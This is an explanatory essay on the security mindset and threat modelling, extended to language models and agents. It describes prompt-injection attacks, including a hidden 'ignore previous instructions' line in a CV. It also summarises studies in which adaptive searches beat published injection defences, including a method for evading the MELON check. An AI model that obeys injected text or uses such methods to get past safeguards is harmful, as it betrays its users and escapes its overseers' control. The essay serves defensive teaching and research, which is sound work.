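# The security mindset and threat modelling, from conventional software to AI systems

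## How builders and attackers look at the same system

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, and which assumptions its safety depends on. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, described it in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008) using two consumer products. One was an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down. The other product was SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove they are theirs. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

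Both products work as designed. The ants arrive, and the identifier leads to the name on file. The flaw is an assumption about the user, that the person filling in the card wants the ants or that the person holding the brush owns the television. Misdirected ants do little harm, which is why the computer scientist Ed Felten discussed them in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*.

Someone taking the builder's view asks whether a system does its job on the inputs its makers expect, while someone taking the attacker's view asks what they could make the same system do for them, whatever its purpose. Schneier described this as a difference between professions, with engineers thinking about how to make things work and security people about how to make them fail. *Security is Mathematics*, a reply from the same month, disputed that only security professionals think this way and held that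 universities had trained people to do so for centuries. Schneier's division is probably too neat, and it seems safer to treat the two views as questions that one person can ask in turn. The security mindset also requires more than what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, which is imagining attacks and blocking each one while leaving the assumption behind them in place.

### The basic vocabulary

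The third example in Schneier's essay comes from a student who picked up her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. Most customers would call that good service, but Schneier asked whether anyone could steal a car just by knowing the last name of someone whose car was being serviced. The example is simple enough to illustrate all the basic vocabulary of the field.

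The coordination centre CERT/CC defines a *vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The dealership's policy, perhaps unwritten, is that cars go back to their owners, and its vulnerability is that a last name is not enough to uphold that policy. Several of the definitions of *vulnerability* collected by the US standards institute NIST also cover weaknesses that an event triggers by accident, which could happen here if two customers named Smith came in on the same afternoon.

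An exploit turns a weakness into an attack. IEEE's *Exploit* describes it as code, data or a sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The vulnerability can exist for years before anyone exploits it. At the dealership, the exploit might be to listen in the waiting room until the attendant calls out a name, then come back an hour later and give that name at the counter.

NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the dealership, these could include the telephone, the online booking page and the box where customers drop their keys after hours, as well as the counter. A caller who learns from the receptionist whose cars are in today has taken data out without touching a car.

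A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system. When a stranger at a counter says his name is Smith and is handed a set of keys, the counter is the boundary. Practitioners don't fully agree on what the term means. In survey figures that the forum Threat Modeling Connect posted under *What’s your definition of ‘trust boundary’?*, 72% of organisations used trust boundaries in their models. The most common definition, at 64%, was a group of things that trust each other, which describes the area inside the line rather than the crossing point. Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, found that some of his students never got past the word "trust". In the new edition he shortens the term to "boundary", as he explains in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*.

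A threat model is a written account of what the defenders are protecting, who might attack it, and what those attackers want, know and can do. The dealership's might run to three lines. The dealership protects customers' cars and keys. The likely thief is an opportunist who can overhear names and lie calmly, but who has no forged papers and no friend on the staff. A dishonest mechanic is a separate problem. Writing this down is useful because an attendant whose checks are too lax to stop one thief may be careful enough to stop another. The student's post asked whether the lax procedure might make sense for the business, and Schneier wondered about the dealer's liability and insurance.

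### The four questions of threat modelling

Threat modelling is the work of producing such an account, and most current versions follow four questions that Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. In his book's introduction, *How To Use This Book*, the first question was "What are you building?" It is now "What are we working on?", and the other three are what can go wrong, what the team intends to do about it, and whether it did a good job.

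*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why the framework asks "What are we working on?" rather than "What are you building?" The word "building" led teams to analyse everything they had ever made, including parts that had become hard to change, whereas "working on" limits the analysis to what is still changing. "You" made the question sound as if it came from a visiting consultant, so it became "we". Teams often answer with a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters, where it goes and who handles it, but a whiteboard sketch is enough.

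The second question expresses the attacker's view in plain words. Shostack avoids asking "what are the threats?" because people then argue over what counts as a threat. More structured methods exist, and he has written a book on one of them, but he does not want the question to depend on them.

The third question allows answers other than a repair. A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. The dealership could ask for identification, or decide that its insurance covers an occasional stolen car. Shostack's example of removing a risk is a company that stops collecting pictures of identity cards at sign-up, because it never uses them again and would have to protect them indefinitely.

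The fourth question has changed the most. It started as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had filed the bugs. Shostack later added whether the participants would do the exercise again or recommend it to colleagues. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners, instead uses the wording "a good enough job", with beginners in mind. Shostack grants that this helps newcomers but objects that "good enough" is hard to assess. Under either wording, a team can answer all four questions conscientiously and still miss a threat, because it has no way of knowing that its list of things that can go wrong is complete.

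The manifesto also differs from Schneier on who can do this work. He thought the mindset was much harder to teach than technical knowledge, but the manifesto lists the "hero threat modeler" among the habits to avoid, on the grounds that the work needs no innate ability or unique mindset. The two positions are partly compatible, since a procedure can make people ask the attacker's question even if it cannot make them good at answering it.

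### What a language model, a prompt and an agent are

The first of the four questions assumes that a team can describe what it is working on. With AI systems this takes some explaining.

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its developers write a training procedure that adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the model's predictions fit its training text. They then train it further on examples and ratings of the behaviour they want. The resulting numbers determine how the model tends to respond to a given text, and no line in the finished product holds a rule such as "do not reveal a customer's address".

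In a typical application, the prompt given to the model combines the developer's instructions with material from other people, such as a user's question, an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the candidate's CV follows in the same prompt. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

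Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party places text in a model's input and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only the ability to write something it will later read.

Some writers, including Schneier and Barath Raghavan in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), also apply the term to users who persuade a chatbot to break its own rules, which is better known as jailbreaking. The difference matters for a threat model because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the recruiting example.

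Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the user's data apart so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation between instructions and data, since they only process text as a series of next tokens. In the terms used above, the trust boundary runs through the middle of the prompt, and nothing enforces it. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted part of the prompt or training the model to give their instructions priority. But both methods rely on a distinction that is not built into the technology, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

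How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the model can reach. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. An agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary searches the mailbox, opens messages, writes the summary and stores a file. Every message it opens is part of the attack surface. A chatbot that follows an injected instruction produces a bad paragraph, but for an agent, David C's rule is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

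### No complete design to compare with

Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability is relative to a policy, so something counts as a flaw because somebody intended otherwise. Conventional security work therefore compares a program with a design. The design specifies who may read which file, and an analyst can check whether the code enforces it. In practice the design always has gaps, so the definition has to allow for implicit policies. The ant company, for example, surely had no written policy on unwanted ants. Once somebody notices such a gap, though, the makers can decide on a rule, write it into the program and check that it is there.

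Neither half of the comparison holds for a trained model. On the program's side, Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical assurance, which holds with some probability and depends on the input and its context. By contrast, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and will then never run its contents as code. An agent is even harder to analyse because it has no fixed program and in effect puts together a new one for every task.

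The design side is no firmer. Developers do publish model specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested these specifications by running twelve leading models on over 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between values. It found principles that contradict each other, passages open to several readings, and too little detail to tell a better answer from a worse one. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent. The study covered the parts of the specifications that deal with a model's character, not those on safety, so it is only indirect evidence about security rules. *Mind the Gap* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Buyl and colleagues, notes that when principles conflict or leave a case open, the resolution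 is left to the training algorithm and the people who rate the model's outputs. Part of the design is therefore settled during training, through thousands of small judgements that no one has written up as policy.

Individual tasks have the same defect. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement of what a task should accomplish from the information needed to check whether the result is right. It finds that most tasks people give to language models are ambiguous on both counts, partly because people state them in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent may have only the user's request as a guide to what the user intends. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project's bug tracker that the work is done. A careful policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. Nobody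 could have written that policy before the user made the request, and it no longer fits if the user asks for a summary of the issue instead. If the agent follows a link to a second issue while summarising and includes that issue too, this may be what the user wanted, or an attacker may have planted the link, and the request alone is not enough to tell which.

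## Why a reliable system can still be insecure

Without a complete design to check an agent against, developers rely heavily on tests. They give the agent many tasks and report how often it fails. This failure rate measures reliability, which engineers traditionally define as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that this definition assumes an operational profile, meaning the distribution of demands the system will meet. A failure rate is therefore an average over typical inputs. An attacker's inputs don't come from that distribution, because the attacker chooses inputs that are likely to make the agent fail.

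### The counting argument

Yudkowsky put numbers on the difference in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose also that 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program do something its designer did not intend. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the average wait for a bad one is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so for practical purposes the program never fails by accident.

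Someone who understands the program may still find a bad input, because they don't have to choose inputs at random. For example, a programmer might leave a maintenance password of 20 random characters in the code. Ordinary traffic would almost certainly never contain it, but anyone who reads the code can type it on the first try.

One speaker in the dialogue suggests that security is harder because the adversary may be more intelligent than the programmer. The other replies that the adversary matters less than the optimisation, because a process that selects for particular outcomes can push a system into states that chance would never reach. If a program had no bad inputs, the adversary's intelligence would make no difference.

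People send questions, forms and invoices, which are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A test set built from past traffic covers roughly the same kinds of input, so bad inputs outside it don't affect the measured failure rate, however many there are.

### One failure in a million

Language models fail far more often than Yudkowsky's imaginary program. If a customer-service model goes wrong on one request in a million and handles a million requests a day, its operator can expect about one random failure a day. The model might misquote a baggage allowance on Monday and refund the wrong amount on Tuesday. The operator can estimate the yearly cost of these failures and set money aside for it.

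Now suppose all the failures come from one odd wording that makes the model approve any refund. Ordinary customers use it by accident about once a day, so the failure rate is the same. An attacker who discovers it can send it a thousand times in an afternoon and collect a thousand refunds. The earlier estimate was correct for ordinary customers, but it was not an upper bound on the loss.

For developers, a repeatable failure is better than an unpredictable one. Rabanser and colleagues compare two equally accurate models, one that fails on a fixed set of tasks and one that fails on a different set each time. They prefer the first because developers can find the faulty cases and put guardrails around them. Their metric for consistent outcomes gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on each task, where p is the fraction of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails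 scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. By this measure, an agent that falls for the same malicious email on every run is perfectly consistent, which helps developers if they find the email before an attacker does.

### What a test of agent reliability covers

Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four parts, measured by twelve metrics in total. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it can handle a reworded request, a changed data format or a tool that times out. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

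The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also used the 26 tasks from τ-bench's airline customer service simulation that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. The team also tried five rewordings of each task and, in a separate condition, injected faults into the agents' tools with a probability of 20%.

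Two years of new models brought only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Most handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same request was reworded. Newer models estimated their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

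Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks from their study, but one of their examples shows how an ordinary lapse can become a vulnerability. An airline agent skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the booking is changed and nobody is harmed. But anyone who guessed a booking reference could exploit the same lapse. If a test measured only the outcome, the agent would pass, so the study scores compliance with the rules separately.

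### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can also simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this comes to about 63%. The table gives some other values.

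| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The 63% recurs because the result is close to 1 − 1/e whenever p is small and n equals 1/p. Three times as many attempts raise it to about 95%.

The same formula explains why tests miss rare failures. Five runs of the 165 GAIA tasks make 825 runs. If every run had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of some serious failure, the whole test would have a 92% chance of showing none, but an attacker who scripted 10,000 tries would probably trigger one.

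Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by predicting failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a query it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a few thousand samples. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. If an attacker sends n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the simpler formula when all the probabilities are equal. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

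To make a forecast, the team ranks the test queries by elicitation probability. Under a suitable logarithmic transformation, the highest values tend to rise in a straight line as the number of queries grows, so the team fits a line to only the ten highest values and extends it. A test with 1,000 queries can show how the worst 1% compares with the worst 0.1%, and the line then gives an estimate for the worst 0.001%, roughly the most dangerous query in 100,000.

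The main experiment concerned requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model generated 100,000 queries. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To limit computation, most of these forecasts used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for a useful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the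 time.

A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a model is ready for release, since a product may receive billions of queries, more than any test can include. But the method depends on future queries resembling the test queries, and Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who do not adapt. They also note that searching for failures directly can find cases too rare to arise in practice. That is a fair reason to leave such cases out of a forecast of accidents, but a weaker reason to ignore them when an attacker may be searching for them.

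### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The formula above applies to an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts. A four-digit combination lock takes up to 10,000 blind guesses, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, 40 guesses are enough. A language model's responses give an attacker much more information than a click. The model may refuse outright, ask a question, or begin the forbidden action and then stop, and each reaction helps the attacker choose what to try next.

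An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. They objected to how researchers usually tested such defences. Some tests used a fixed list of attack texts that had worked on earlier models. Others ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and didn't adjust it to the defence. The original papers on most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

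For prompt injection, the team mainly used an automated search. One language model writes a malicious text, which the defended agent reads during a task, and a second language model scores the agent's reaction from 1 to 10. The first model then receives a selection of earlier attempts with their scores, including the best ones, and writes improved versions. This repeats for up to 800 queries to the agent. The team notes that using only a yes or no instead of a score would make the search random.

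The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office and travel tasks while reading data containing the attacker's text. The figures below are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The last column leaves out cases in which the search never succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
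|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Separate model screens for attacks | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Separate model screens for attacks | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Separate model screens for attacks | 28% | 90% | 22 |
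| PIGuard | Separate model screens for attacks | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second, harmless task | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted attack best, but agents protected by it completed only 39% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini are perhaps the clearest example of how fixed tests can mislead. The standard template never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a developer who used only that test would have concluded that the model was already secure. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases, and against the defended versions in 47% to 81%.

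The remaining defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%. Against four other defences, the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which tried different attacks and adjusted itself towards those that scored well. The team also gave it the methodology section of the paper describing each defence. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another trained defence. The fourth, Data Sentinel, checks whether incoming text distracts a second model from repeating a secret key. The attacking model got past that check and still redirected the target to a different task.

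MELON shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. It runs the agent twice, the second time with an instruction only to summarise what the tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. Without these details, the search succeeded 76% of the time against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. Once the team supplied them, the search soon found a text that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was summarising a file. The second run then no longer repeated the malicious actions of the first, and the success rate rose to 95%.

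Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Individual submissions seldom worked. Only 0.4% succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it answers and was protected by MELON. By the formula above, 500 independent attempts at that rate have an 87% chance of at least one success, so the rate is less reassuring than it might look as a failure rate. The real attempts were not independent, and the participants varied greatly in skill. As a group, they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison with the automated search, which succeeded in 69%.

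These percentages are a poor guide to current products, since the models date from 2025 or earlier. The team also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because the attack could not have worked against such defences in most of the chosen scenarios. But the case against fixed tests doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a fixed test measures only how a defence handles attacks already published.

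### Attackers with limited time and money

Most attackers do not have a research team, and many use simple methods. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and they wanted to find out whether a defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. In their main search, the attacker saw a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a criminal emailing a malicious message to a stranger's assistant would not see. The team accepts that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them reasonable as one layer among several. If a threat model covers only people who copy old attack texts from the internet, the fixed-attack column is the relevant one, and PIGuard's drop from 30% to 0% is a real improvement.

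The objection is weaker than it looks because the searches were short. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. An attacker who can't observe the victim's agent can often rehearse on their own account with the same product. Only one person has to do the search, since others can reuse the result. Somebody once had to discover the texts in the fixed lists, and people with no particular skill can now paste them in. An attacker's effort depends on what they stand to gain, so a defender who relies on attackers being poor or lazy should write that assumption into the threat model.

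A defence can be secure if beating it takes enough resources. Encryption depends on this, since breaking a good cipher by brute force would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues distinguish that level of difficulty from a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat in a day.

Average reliability is the right measure when nobody is deliberately choosing inputs that make the system fail. A museum that uses a model to transcribe its own old catalogue cards can estimate from a random sample how many the model will get wrong. The acceptable error rate depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, yet be unacceptable working alone. If an insurer used the museum's model to read claim forms,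 the error rate on a random sample would still predict mistakes on honest claims, but it would be a poor predictor of losses from claimants who had learned which wording the model misreads in their favour.

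## The gap between intended and actual behaviour

Conventional software has bad inputs for an attacker to find because the machine a programmer builds can enter states that the machine they intended could not. The security researcher Thomas Dullien defined this idea exactly in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). Exploit writers already used the term "weird machines", which *What are Weird Machines?*, a Dartmouth College web page, traces to a 2009 talk. Dullien also proved that a programmer can design some software so that an attacker gains nothing by corrupting its memory once, a result he calls somewhat counterintuitive.

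### The intended machine and its emulator

Dullien begins by modelling the software the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and a rule that determines the next state and the output from the current state and input. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person walking through locks it again. Real programs have far more states, but a computer's memory is finite, so the same description fits them in principle. Dullien calls the developer's design the intended finite-state machine. Developers seldom write it out in full.

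Developers have only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes it behave like the intended machine. Dullien treats this program as an emulator. Like the policy in CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, the intended machine is the standard that a flaw departs from.

The computer has many more states than the machine it emulates, and Dullien divides them into three groups. A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs on the way from one sane state to another, for example when the program has written half of a new record. To count as transitory, the program must always finish the step, whatever input arrives, and output nothing until then. Every other state is a weird state, which matches nothing in the intended design. If the turnstile's controller keeps its state in a memory cell that can hold 256 values, with 0 for locked and 1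 for unlocked, the other 254 values are weird states.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or a damaged copy of the program on disk can put a program into a weird state. The program usually keeps running and applies instructions written for sane states to whatever is now in memory. So if the controller opens the gate whenever the value isn't 0, a value of 173 will open it.

### An exploit as a program written in inputs

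Developers think of their code as the program and the inputs as data. An attacker can't change the code but can choose the inputs, so for the attacker the inputs are the program, and the code determines what each input does. Dullien points out that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

The attacker's description makes little practical difference while the program stays in sane states, because every input leads to another state that the design allows. In a weird state, the same inputs can have effects that nobody planned, and the attacker can string them together. Dullien calls the resulting computing device a weird machine. Its instructions are awkward to use and undocumented, so the attacker has to study the program to work out what they do.

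Exploitation has three stages. The attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird one, and sends inputs that make it violate a security property, such as "nobody can get a secret without its password". The exploit is that sequence of inputs. If no sequence of inputs from a weird state can break a security property, that state is a malfunction but not a vulnerability.

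### One flipped bit against two versions of a server

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, all nonzero 32-bit numbers. If someone sends a pair with a new password, the server stores it. If someone sends a password it already holds, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. An attacker should do no better than guessing, so after n outputs the chance that one of them is a defender's randomly chosen secret should be at most n/2³², where 2³² is about 4.3 billion.

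He wrote the server twice. The flat-array version keeps passwords and secrets side by side in one row of memory cells and searches the row from the beginning each time. The linked-list version keeps each pair in a three-cell record, along with the address of the next record. It is faster because the server visits only records in use. A similar chain of addresses connects the free records.

The attacker in this example can stop the program at any moment and flip one bit of their choice anywhere in memory, except in the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. Few real attackers have this much control. Dullien chose such a strong attacker because a design that resists one also resists weaker ones.

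To attack the linked-list version, the attacker stores and removes a few pairs of their own until the records lie in a convenient order. One of the attacker's records occupies cells 6 to 8, and the defender's record follows in cells 9 to 11. Another of the attacker's records contains the address 6. The attacker flips the last bit of that address, changing it to 7, so the server starts reading the record one cell too late.

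| Cell | What the server stored there | How the server reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | – |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Address of the next record | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Address of the next record |
| 10 | Defender's secret | – |
| 11 | Address of the next record | – |

The attacker now sends their own secret as if it were a password. The server finds it in cell 7, prints cell 8 and marks cells 7 to 9 as a free record. To do so, it writes 12, the address of the next free record, into cell 9, the last of the three, replacing the defender's password. The attacker then sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret. After the flip, the attack takes two requests, both in the normal format.

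The flat array contains no addresses, so a flipped bit can change only a password or a secret. Dullien lists five possible effects. Three lead to another sane state by altering a password, altering a secret, or turning a password into zero, which empties the slot. An attacker who knows the password could do the same by retrieving the pair and, if necessary, storing a changed version, while one who doesn't know it learns nothing by flipping one of its bits. The other two effects produce weird states, in which two pairs share a password or a pair has a secret of zero. Dullien shows that an attacker without the bit flip can obtain every output these states yield.

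Imitating the flip may take extra requests, because the changed pair has to end up in the same place in the row. The attacker might have to fill up to 4,999 slots with dummy pairs and then empty them, which takes 9,998 requests, rounded by Dullien to 10,000. An attacker with the bit flip therefore does no better than an ordinary attacker who makes 10,000 more attempts, and the chance of guessing a 32-bit number in 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 430,000.

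The proof covers one flip in one tiny program, and it assumes the program is secure when nobody tampers with its memory. The safer version is also slower, because it may have to search all 5,000 slots. Both versions have the same intended machine, and a test of ordinary requests would not tell them apart, but they differ in what an attacker can do from the weird states.

Dullien therefore prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program over defences that block one way of exploiting a flaw. He compares blocking one way to banning a single idiom in a programming language, since an attacker has to find a replacement only once and can then reuse it. What Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia" has the same weakness.

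### What developers want, write down and get

In conventional software, developers write a program that may not do what they want. A trained model adds a step, because developers don't write its behaviour directly. They write instructions, a specification and a training signal of examples and ratings, and the training process produces the behaviour. This material may fail to express what the developers want, which is one source of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task. The model may also learn something other than what the material was meant to teach.

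SecAlign, the training method behind the MetaSecAlign model that Nasr and colleagues broke, is a good example. Its developers wanted a model that ignores instructions in untrusted text, so they trained it on pairs of answers to requests whose data contained an injected instruction. In each pair, the preferred answer follows the user and the rejected one follows the injection. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured other effects of this training on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model answered 93.0% correctly and the SecAlign version 92.2%. With one worked example in the prompt, the original scored 93.7% and the SecAlign version 2.0%, although these prompts contained no untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the model learned accidental features of its training data, which consisted of single exchanges without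 worked examples. The aim and the training pairs both look sensible, so a reviewer who read them would probably have missed the problem.

Dullien's idea of input as program applies well to language models. His attacker needed a corrupted bit before ordinary requests could do anything unplanned. Developers program a language model by writing to it in ordinary language, and anyone whose text reaches the model can use the same language without corrupting anything.

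His definition of a weird state does not apply well to AI models, because it requires a complete intended machine to compare with, and the specifications for models are too incomplete to provide one. For instance, nobody could tell from the request alone whether the agent that followed a link to a second issue in the bug tracker was in a weird state.

Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily settle the question either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied the tags developers use to mark each part of a prompt as coming from the user, a tool or another source. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put text written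 by real users inside tool tags, and the style of the text outweighed the tag. Across four models, the probe still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

How strongly the injected command registered as user text also predicted whether the attack worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, 2% succeeded in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. But if the result is general, a hijacked model is in a state that would be appropriate if the user had written the text, and its activations may barely show that the text came from elsewhere.

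Developers can specify a single security property even without a complete description of how a system should behave. For example, they can require that text marked as data never act as an instruction. Databases already have this property when programmers use them correctly.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

Suppose a library's website looks up loans by inserting a visitor's card number between quotation marks in a database command. A visitor types a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the card number and the rest as part of the command, so it lists everyone's loans. The programmer could filter out quotation marks, but somebody may find another way to write the attack.

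With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the card number. The database parses the command without the visitor's text, then uses that text only as a value to compare with stored card numbers. A visitor who types a condition gets no results, because no card has that number. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's comparison of the two attacks, David C explains that this solves the problem at its root because the database can enforce SQL's distinction between instructions, which it carries out, and data, which it stores or uses in a query.

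A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from everything in the prompt. A label such as "the following is only data" is more text in the same prompt. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can always reword them.

David C insists on the difference between prompt injection and SQL injection because he fears that developers who expect a similar fix for both will build models into most applications and cause a similar wave of breaches. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, few of which had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attack rare.

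### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, an office print service might be able to read every file on the network and print any file an employee names. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file can ask the service to print it, and the service will do so because it has permission to read the file.

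The usual fix is to check the permissions of the person making the request instead of those of the service. This works because the print service can identify who sent each request. A model that reads an email can't reliably tell whether a sentence in it is a request from its user or from a stranger, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The probes of Ye and colleagues suggest one reason for this confusion. David C concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly by limiting what the model can do, and should consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

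### Putting the missing distinction into the model

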